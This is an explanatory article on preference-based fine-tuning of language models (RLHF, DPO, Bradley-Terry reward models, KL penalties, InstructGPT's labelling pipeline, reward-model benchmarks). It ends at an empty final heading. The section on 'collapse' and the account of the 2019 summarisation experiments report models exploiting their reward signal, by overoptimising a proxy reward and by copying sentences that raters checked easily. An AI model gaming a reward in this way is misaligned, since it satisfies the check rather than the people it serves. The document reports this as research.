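# Preference-based fine-tuning of language models: from RLHF to DPO, why preferences are used, and how the models can collapse

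## The quantities that preference training changes

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model on judgments that one answer is better than another. Developers apply it once a model can already write fluent text and follow instructions. They use it mostly for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as tone, helpfulness or a sensible refusal. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second network, the reward model, to human comparisons and then train the language model to score highly on it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method from a 2017 experiment with Atari games to InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, and then to ChatGPT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simpler alternative,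 now known as DPO, which drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

RLHF and DPO both change the probability that a model assigns to each possible response. Most of what can go wrong in this training is also visible in those probabilities.

### From tokens to whole responses

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each step a neural network takes in all the tokens so far and produces a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. Multiplying that list by a large matrix gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so one more function, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities:

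P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_V))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, V is the size of the vocabulary, and exp(z) is e raised to the power z. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Because the probabilities always sum to one, training that lowers one token's probability raises that of at least one other token, whether or not anyone intended it.

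To write a response, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again, until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write as one factor per token, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it:

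π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. Products like this shrink fast. A response of 200 tokens, each with a comfortable probability of 0.9, has a probability below one in a billion. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three-token response has a log-probability of −0.69 − 0.22 − 0.11 = −1.02, and the 200-token response has one of about −21. (All logarithms here are natural ones.)

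Long responses thus have very low log-probabilities regardless of their quality, so the raw value is hard to interpret on its own. The change in a response's log-probability during training, or the difference between the log-probabilities two models assign to it, is usually more informative.

### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A model gets its first useful probabilities from pretraining, in which developers adjust the network's parameters to maximize the log-probability of billions or trillions of tokens of text. The negative of this log-probability is the loss, which training minimizes.

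A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the example of Meta's pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base completing the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, whose further training included preference data, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

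Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step from one behaviour towards the other. Developers collect prompts with good written responses and train the model to imitate the responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the response tokens count towards it. In an example from *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025), the prompt asks for the square of 2 and the response is "The result is 4." The model uses the prompt as context but is trained to predict only the response, so it does not learn to write users' questions.

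SFT changes a model much less than pretraining does. Xiao and Zhu put the usual dataset at tens or hundreds of thousands of examples, or fewer if the examples are very good. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is typically ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining. For the openly documented model OLMo 2, Lambert gives a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. SFT raises the probability of responses that somebody wrote as good examples, but its dataset has no responses marked as bad.

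### Policy, reference model and preference pair

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. A language model's action is its response, so its policy is the probability distribution π(y | x) over all possible responses y to a prompt x. The literature on preference training therefore calls the model being trained "the policy".

Before preference training starts, developers save a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model or π_ref, and measure drift from it. The reference is most often the SFT model, though Lambert notes that it can also be a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. When a team has a public preference dataset but not the SFT model that generated its responses, Rafailov and colleagues build a substitute reference by training a model to imitate the preferred responses.

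When the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, as it normally does, the two agree on every response at first. From then on, the log-ratio

log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

records how far the policy has moved on one particular response. It is positive if the response has become more likely, negative if it has become less likely, and zero if nothing has changed.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as better (the chosen response) and one as worse (the rejected response). Xiao and Zhu give the example of a user who asks how to live a more environmentally friendly life and a model that produces four answers. Annotators rank switching to a bicycle or an electric car first, local farm produce second, owning fewer possessions third and going off-grid last. Any two of these answers make a pair. The off-grid answer is rejected in every pair that includes it, not because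 it is false or harmful but because annotators judged it less useful than the others. A pair records which response was preferred, but not how large the difference was or whether either response was any good.

### A prompt with four possible responses

Real prompts have more possible responses than anyone could list. The mechanics are easier to follow with an invented prompt that has only four.

| Response | Quality | Reference probability | Reward |
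|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | 0.50 | 2 |
| B | as good as A | 0.20 | 2 |
| C | mediocre | 0.20 | 1 |
| D | wrong | 0.10 | −1 |

The reward is a single number for how good a response is. Nobody observes this number when real people judge responses. Rafailov and colleagues, like most of the field, assume that it underlies people's judgments and try to recover it from them. The two numerical columns are independent. The reference model produces A two and a half times as often as B, although the two are equally good, and it gives the wrong answer one time in ten. Its average reward is 0.50 × 2 + 0.20 × 2 + 0.20 × 1 − 0.10 × 1 = 1.5, and the maximum possible is 2.

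### The Bradley–Terry model

Something has to connect hidden rewards to visible choices. The standard connection is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, and chess ratings rest on essentially the same one. It uses the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid of zero is 0.5. Large positive inputs give values near 1 and large negative inputs give values near 0. The Bradley–Terry model takes the chance that a judge prefers one response to another to be the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards:

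P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The middle expression is the softmax again, this time with two rewards in place of a vocabulary of logits.

In the toy case, A beats C with probability σ(2 − 1) = σ(1), or 73%, and beats D with probability σ(2 − (−1)) = σ(3), or 95%. The difference between A and B is zero, so each wins with probability 50%. The model thus allows for noise, since roughly one judge in four prefers the mediocre answer to the good one, and one in twenty prefers the wrong answer.

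This is a fairly strong assumption about people, because it means that the odds for some comparisons determine the odds for others. C beats D with probability σ(2), or 88%, which is odds of 7.4 to 1. A beats C at odds of 2.7 to 1, so under the model A must beat D at the product of the two, 20 to 1. Real judges' preferences need not follow this rule. A group of judges can even prefer A to C, C to D and D to A, which no set of rewards can reproduce. Lambert considers the formula a useful approximation that often works well in RLHF, which seems about right.

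Adding the same constant c to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the formula uses only differences between rewards, and (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂. If we add 10 to the rewards in the toy case, they become 12, 12, 11 and 9. A's reward is still one point higher than C's and three points higher than D's, so the probabilities are still 73% and 95%. Rafailov and colleagues state a more general version, in which the constant may differ between prompts. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore cannot establish whether a reward of 2 on one prompt is better than a reward of 1 on another. The zero point is a convention, and developers often set it so that the average reward is zero.

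The scale of the rewards does affect the preference probabilities. Doubling every reward doubles the differences, and A would then beat C 88% of the time.

### KL divergence

Rewards describe which responses people want. A separate measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, describes how far the policy has moved from the reference model in trying to supply them:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × log (π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

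The sum runs over all possible responses y. It is the average log-ratio, with each response weighted by how often the policy now produces it. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. The table below gives its value for several policies that training might reach in the toy case.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Average reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
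| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Mild shift | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 1.79 | 0.07 |
| A and B in their old proportion | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.36 |
| Only A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Only B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

The last three policies earn the same reward but differ in their KL divergence from the reference model. The divergence is lowest for the policy that keeps both good answers and highest for the one that puts all its probability on B, which the reference model seldom produced. RLHF subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward, so among policies with equal reward it favors the one with the lowest divergence.

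Nobody can compute this sum for a real model, so practitioners estimate it by sampling responses from the policy, computing each one's log-probability under both models, and averaging the differences. A single sample can give a poor estimate. If the mildly shifted policy produces D, the log-ratio is log(0.03 / 0.10) = −1.20, although the true divergence is never negative.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two models, so it is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although many practitioners call it "KL distance". For the mild shift, swapping the models changes the value from 0.07 to 0.09. For the policy that gives only A, the swapped value is infinite, because the reference model still produces three responses to which the policy assigns zero probability.

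### Four meanings of "collapse"

Researchers use "collapse", or a similar word, for four failures with different causes. In reward overoptimisation, the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while real quality falls, because, as Lambert explains, the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. In likelihood displacement, the chosen responses become less likely, which can happen because the loss depends on the gap between chosen and rejected responses. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer "No" to "Never" and often saw the probability of "Yes" rise sharply. In catastrophic collapse, the updates do not shrink towards zero and the output degenerates into gibberish. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a model trained only to make certain responses less likely. In diversity collapse, the policy narrows to a few high-reward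 responses, because reward alone does not favour keeping a variety.

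## Why train on comparisons instead of demonstrations or scores

Suppose a developer wants a model that summarises posts from the discussion site Reddit. People could write summaries for the model to imitate. They could also score the model's own summaries, or pick the better of two. A program could also score the summaries, for example by counting the words each one shares with a summary a person wrote. Most developers use more than one of these methods.

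Four reasons are usually given for training on comparisons: judging an answer is easier than writing one, people who use a numerical scale differently can still agree on how to rank answers, imitation never shows a model which of its own outputs are bad, and many goals have no metric that a program could compute. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

### What imitation leaves out

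SFT gives every token of a written answer the same weight in the loss. Suppose the answer is "The flight leaves at nine". A model that gives "leaves" a probability of 0.3 and "departs" a higher one has a loss of 1.20 on that token. A model that gives "nine" a probability of 0.3 and "ten" a higher one has the same loss on "nine", even though "departs" would keep the meaning and "ten" would give the wrong time.

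*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) raises this objection and adds two more. Imitation pushes a model towards all the demonstrations, including the poor ones. And a model that has only been trained to continue human text can go wrong when it has to continue its own. Comparisons help with all three problems because raters judge text that the model produced. If the model often writes "ten", raters will see this and mark it down, and they can do so even when the alternative is also weak.

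Demonstrations can be worse than they look. The same researchers found that raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the "highlights" that a standard dataset supplies as the reference summary. They looked closely at 20 cases in which the preference was strong. The highlights omitted a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10, so a model that imitated the highlights perfectly would have learned to make things up.

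Demonstrations can also be used to train a reward model. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) does this without any human comparisons, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The method compares well with others that use only demonstrations, but it remains unclear how it would compare with training on real preference data. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar advantage over plain imitation, but its method needed a synthetic preference dataset to train the reward model.

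### The experiments of 2017 to 2020

The claim that judging is easier than doing is most convincing when nobody can do the task. Nobody can show a simulated one-legged robot how to do a backflip, but almost anyone can recognise a backflip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a training method based on this difference. Raters watched pairs of one- or two-second video clips and chose the better clip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. The researchers used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a neural network reward function to these choices. At the same time, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent to maximise the predicted reward, and raters kept comparing new clips.

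The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to grade it. With 700 human comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were mixed. Human feedback beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the racing game Enduro, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. At Q*bert the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each result with human raters comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

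Training the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour, with the researchers as raters. Contractors in the other experiments needed three to five seconds per comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 judgments would have cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing for one Atari run.

With preferences alone, an agent that explores these games at random may never reach an interesting situation, which would leave raters little basis for comparing its clips. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), therefore began with imitation and then used comparisons to improve on it. Language model training normally follows the same order.

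*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Raters read an excerpt from a book and picked the most cheerful of four possible continuations or, in a second task, the most vividly descriptive. After training on 5,000 such choices, raters preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model on an automatic measure of cheerfulness, a classifier fitted to Amazon reviews, but raters preferred the model trained on human choices 77% of the time.

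Summarisation went less well, although the win rates were higher. With 60,000 human judgments, the model beat human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. But it had learned to copy, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. Raters liked a program that always copied the first three sentences even more. The researchers had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and raters could quickly confirm that a summary was accurate by checking that its sentences were copied. Copying was not what the researchers had wanted, though it did keep the summaries truthful. They found 26 of 30 Reddit summaries accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained by imitation. Judging may be easier than writing, but judging well still takes more effort than judging quickly, and a model learns from whatever the raters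 actually check.

Stiennon and colleagues responded by supervising their raters more closely. They trained them, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. On a subset of the comparisons, raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The project collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and trained models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smaller model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries even more often, about 65% of the time after a correction for the summaries' greater length.

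These results show that adding careful comparisons to ordinary demonstrations helps a great deal. They are often taken to show that comparisons beat demonstrations, but they don't establish that an hour of judging is worth more than an hour of writing. The imitation-trained models learned from summaries that Reddit users had written for their own posts, whereas the comparisons took trained raters thousands of hours. A fair test would have spent the same hours on writing excellent summaries. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and explain that such a baseline was too expensive.

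### Scores and comparisons

A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while a score from 1 to 10 carries up to 3.3 bits. Scores would therefore be more informative if people gave them consistently. Ziegler and colleagues started with such scores but abandoned them. Two good raters often ranked answers in the same order but gave them different scores. When scores bunched around 7 and 8, simple strategies could be enough to pass the quality checks. Raters also changed their standards during training as they adjusted to the changing outputs.

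Raters can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments on a five-point scale, individual raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the two ends of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. Raters agreed more closely on comparisons: each rater's ordering correlated with the group's at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), which used eight raters, also found that comparing image captions was faster and more consistent than scoring them.

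Comparisons do not always produce more agreement than scores. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (2018) measured agreement between raters of machine translations with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.24 for comparisons and 0.23 for five-point scores, but the figure for scores rose to 0.28 once the researchers standardised each rater's scores to remove differences in how people used the scale. Standardising can therefore correct part of the scale problem, at least when each rater has judged enough items. Raters were still more consistent with their own earlier judgments when comparing (0.51 against 0.40).

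Comparisons can also be easier for a network to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested this by fitting the reward function either to comparisons or to exact scores from the simulator. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, where the size of the reward varied widely, but neither was consistently better on Atari. Because no human gave these scores, the test doesn't show how reliably people would produce them.

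Scores and comparisons may measure different things. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both for the same responses and found that the order implied by people's scores disagreed with their direct choices in 58% of 500 comparisons. That figure overstates the conflict, since it counts a pair with equal scores as a disagreement whenever the rater later chose a winner. But some of the conflict was real, as in one case where raters gave the denser answer a higher score but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together. Some mismatch is therefore likely when a model is trained on comparisons and evaluated with scores, or the reverse.

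### Strength of preference

The Bradley–Terry model estimates strength of preference from how often raters disagree. In the earlier toy example, it places A further above D than above C because A beats D 95% of the time but beats C only 73% of the time. If raters never made mistakes, A would beat both every time, and the two differences would look identical.

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) argues that, in practice, comparisons don't capture how much better one answer is than another. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with one, and nearly everyone prefers sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both win rates are close to 100%, so the model treats the two improvements as equally important. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, which isn't enough to estimate a win rate for that pair.

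Comparisons don't record how much better one answer is than another, which matters when a model can improve on some prompts only by getting worse on others. In an example from Whitfill and Slocum, one model corrects a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units to the user, while another polishes the style of two other answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but the first is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm that uses only comparisons can always pick the best available model. They also observed such trade-offs in an ordinary DPO run, where the overall loss fell but the loss on 27% of the validation prompts ended higher than it started.

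One way to measure how strongly raters prefer an answer is to ask how much they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Five raters did this for more than 25,000 pairs and took roughly 6 to 10% longer per pair. A model trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. Some of that gain is expected, because the test used the same kind of answer as the training, but the approach also improved results on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of chat quality. Asking for strength adds little enough time that it seems worth trying when some mistakes are much worse than others.

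### Disagreement and cyclic preferences

Careful raters still disagree about which summary is better. Stiennon and colleagues print a Reddit post by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she fears crying in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary mentions both the dress and her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four of the seven raters preferred the first.

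If four of seven readers prefer the first of two summaries and three prefer the second, the Bradley–Terry model gives the first a reward that is higher by log(4/3), or 0.29. A policy that only maximises reward would always write the first summary, so three readers in seven would always get the one they liked less. The model would give the same difference if all seven readers were nearly indifferent but leaned slightly towards the first, so a single reward per response cannot show whether readers disagree or have only weak preferences.

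The outcome therefore depends on who the raters are. Of the 21 raters who answered a survey in that project, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and none was 60 or older. Their backgrounds may hardly matter for summaries of relationship advice, but they would matter more for political or religious questions.

Disagreement is also one source of the cycles that no set of rewards can reproduce. Suppose three raters rank a brief answer, a detailed one and a friendly one:

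| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | brief | detailed | friendly |
| Rater 2 | detailed | friendly | brief |
| Rater 3 | friendly | brief | detailed |

Each rater is consistent, but two out of three prefer the brief answer to the detailed one, two prefer the detailed answer to the friendly one, and two prefer the friendly answer to the brief one. Social choice theorists call this a Condorcet cycle. A Bradley–Terry model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every comparison when the true figure is 67%.

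*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle, such as a majority preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If at least three raters' rankings are random draws from a standard statistical model, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. A prompt has an enormous number of possible responses, so some cycle almost certainly exists. The theorem does not settle how often cycles occur among the few answers a trained model is likely to give, or how much harm they do there.

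One way around the problem is to predict the winner of each pair directly, without scoring responses individually. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a model of this type that can represent cycles. Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, treats training as a game between two language models, won by the one whose response people would prefer. Liu and colleagues prove that if no single response beats every other by a majority, the solution to this game always spreads probability over several responses. Fully optimised RLHF tends to settle on one response when the KL penalty is close to zero, but the two methods differ less when the penalty is substantial.

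### Tasks that a program can check

When answers can be checked reliably, preferences are a poor substitute. By 2026, much of the training in mathematics and programming uses verifiable rewards instead. The developer samples several answers from the model, compares each result with a known solution or runs the code against unit tests, and rewards the answers that pass. The rewards don't depend on raters' tastes, and nobody has to compare long proofs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 (2025) this way on mathematics and code, but still used reward models fitted to preferences to train it for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

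Other automatic measures deserve less trust. ROUGE, a long-established measure for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written reference. It therefore measures only resemblance to good work, whereas a unit test checks that code does something specific. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with raters about 57% of the time on summaries from imitation-trained models. On the better summaries from their preference-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their reward models still agreed with raters 62% of the time.

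Judgment is still needed for tone, the usefulness of advice, the quality of a summary and the decision to refuse a request. It also matters in programming, since code can pass every test and still be impossible to maintain.

### AI judges

Another language model can make the judgment instead of a person. A developer shows it two responses, with instructions on what to look for, and records its choice as a preference label. Bansal and colleagues paid $600, or about 1.3 cents each, for 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. That price covered running each comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders. If the choice changed, they counted the pair as a tie. The model agreed with the majority of three human raters 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth human.

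Newer judges do better, at least on everyday comparisons. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) checked an AI judge against one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese, on about 100 comparisons per language. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.63 and 0.66. When neither the judge nor the speaker called a tie, they picked the same winner 88 to 93% of the time. With only one speaker per language, we can't tell how many of the disagreements were the judge's errors and how many were ordinary differences between two people.

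AI judges have faults of their own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates AI judges for a dental hygiene coach, reviews evidence that the order of the responses affects their verdicts and that they favour their own text. Their agreement with people also varies with the task and the raters' expertise. Even a consistent judge may not agree with people. In one study the paper cites, two small judges gave highly repeatable verdicts that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

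Comparing responses seems easier than scoring them for AI judges, as well as for people. *MENLO* (2025), which covers 47 languages, found that showing judges two responses side by side raised their accuracy at identifying the preferred one by up to 18%. But *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) warns that side-by-side judging magnifies small differences in tone or style and can produce cycles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A) even with a single judge.

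An AI judge that agrees with human raters is only as reliable as their judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that raters sometimes have no real opinion on a question and answer according to its wording. A judge that matches those answers can repeat them across millions of comparisons, even though they don't reflect real preferences. The paper recommends testing whether a judge's verdict changes when only the wording of the question changes. The same test would be just as useful for human raters.

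## Collecting comparisons and training a reward model

InstructGPT is still the usual reference for turning human judgments into a reward model because OpenAI published the procedure in unusual detail. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps: supervised fine-tuning of GPT-3 on human-written responses, training a reward model on human rankings of the model's own responses, and reinforcement learning against that reward model.

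### Labellers and prompts

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked responses and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

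InstructGPT's labellers had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but the researchers reversed that order for the final evaluation. The reward model therefore learned somewhat different priorities from the ones people later used to judge InstructGPT.

Most prompts came from customers who tried an earlier version of the model in OpenAI's web interface. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from each user and filtered personal information out of the training data. They also kept each user's prompts within a single split (training, validation or test), because close variants of the same prompt in the training and test sets could have made the reward model look better than it was.

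Labellers wrote most of the roughly 13,000 training prompts in the SFT dataset, because customers of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their requests as instructions. The reward model's dataset had about 33,000 training prompts, four-fifths of them from customers. SFT ran for 16 passes over its data. Loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass, but further passes still improved human ratings and reward model scores, so the researchers used the reward model's scores to choose the final SFT model.

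### From rankings to comparisons

For each prompt in the reward model's dataset, a labeller saw four to nine responses. Most came from SFT models and some from models that had already been through reinforcement learning. The labeller rated each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked all the responses, with ties allowed.

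A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. Ranking saves the labeller a lot of reading, since 36 separate comparisons would show them 72 responses instead of nine. Rankings for 33,000 prompts produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties.

But 36 comparisons from one ranking contain much less information than 36 comparisons from different prompts. The researchers first shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. With nine responses to a prompt, each response appears in eight comparisons. Shuffling scatters those eight across the dataset, so one pass can update the model on the same text eight times, and the model tended to overfit whenever it saw data more than once.

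Ouyang and colleagues fixed this by keeping each prompt's comparisons together as one element of a batch, the group of examples used for a single update. The model scores each of the nine responses once, and the loss for the prompt is the average over all 36 pairs. Overfitting within the pass stopped, and validation accuracy improved considerably. Training also took less compute, because the network processed each response once instead of once per comparison. Each batch held 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 comparisons.

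### The network and its loss

To make a reward model, developers take a language model and replace the final matrix, which produces its logits, with a layer that has a single output. The network takes the prompt and a complete response as input and returns one number, the reward. Ouyang and colleagues describe the starting point as the SFT model, but their final reward model started from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned on public language datasets. They attribute this to the project's history and found similar results from both starting points.

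The loss for one comparison follows from the Bradley–Terry model:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives two responses scores of 1.5 and 0.5. If the labeller chose the first, the difference is 1, σ(1) is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller chose the second, the difference is −1, σ(−1) is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.69 either way, so an average loss near 0.69 means the model has learned almost nothing.

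The slope of the loss determines how hard each comparison pushes the scores apart, and it equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the slope is 0.27 if the model scores the two responses in the correct order and 0.73 if it scores them in the wrong one. The slope shrinks as the probability of the labeller's choice rises, but it never reaches zero.

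The average loss on new data should not reach zero, because labellers disagree. If 73% of them prefer the first of two responses, the loss is lowest when the model scores that response about 1 point higher than the other. The average loss is then 0.73 × 0.31 + 0.27 × 1.31, or about 0.58. A training loss far below the validation loss therefore suggests that the model has memorised individual judgments.

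OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size, including the largest, which had 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower validation loss, but its training was less stable. This was a particular problem because the reward model also supplied the starting weights for the value function, a network that predicts rewards during reinforcement learning. The larger model would also have needed much more compute, and in early experiments the smaller one produced equally strong policies.

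The zero point of the scores is arbitrary, so before reinforcement learning the researchers subtracted a constant to make the labellers' demonstrations score 0 on average. If the demonstrations had averaged 1.8, a raw score of 2.3 would become 0.5. The subtraction doesn't change any rankings, but a positive score now means that the reward model rates the response above the average demonstration.

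### Agreement and accuracy

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A separate group, who produced no training data and did not take the screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Stiennon and colleagues reported similar figures for summaries.

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. To test whether accuracy held for new labellers, Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained on four groups at a time. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers whose judgments were in the training data and 69.6% for those left out. The small drop suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences that the labellers shared, though the same company had selected and instructed all the labellers.

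A reward model with 72% accuracy predicts a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller's choice does, though that accuracy would be poor for a spam filter. Each test treats one person's choice as correct, and when people disagree, no single set of scores can match them all.

The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy can be higher than the rate at which labellers agree. Suppose that 84% of labellers prefer the more popular response in every pair. Two random labellers then agree 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of the time, but a model that always picks the popular response is right 84% of the time. If instead labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, 73% agreement means a ceiling of 73%. Labeller agreement of 72.6% could therefore mean a ceiling anywhere from about 73 to 84%. A team needs several judgments per pair to know how much its model could still improve. Accuracy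 well above that range on a similar dataset would more likely be due to leaked test data than to an excellent model.

### Current benchmarks

Developers who download a reward model, or want to compare theirs with others, usually start with a public benchmark. The first widely used one was RewardBench (2024), which consists of response pairs on chat, reasoning and safety. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished requests from real users. The reward model usually has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score on pairs.

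The benchmark covers factuality, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties. The ties test uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than any gap between correct ones. Otherwise training would push the policy towards a single colour. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. The best model at publication averaged 84% but scored only 66% on precise instructions.

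*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark with two parts. The first contains 16,038 votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. The second contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, which a program can mark as right or wrong. All 32 responses to a prompt come from the same model, so the reward model has to find real errors among similar texts, much as it must during training. The best reward model picked the correct response in 69% of pairs.

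The benchmarks and their uses have become more specialised. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists versions for long documents, images and individual users' tastes. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses RewardBench 2 alongside RMB, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and JudgeBench, which has 620 response pairs written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Accuracy is the main measure in most of them. Another measure is calibration, meaning whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated models on RewardBench 2 also tended to be accurate, but the calibration and accuracy rankings did not fully match.

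### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

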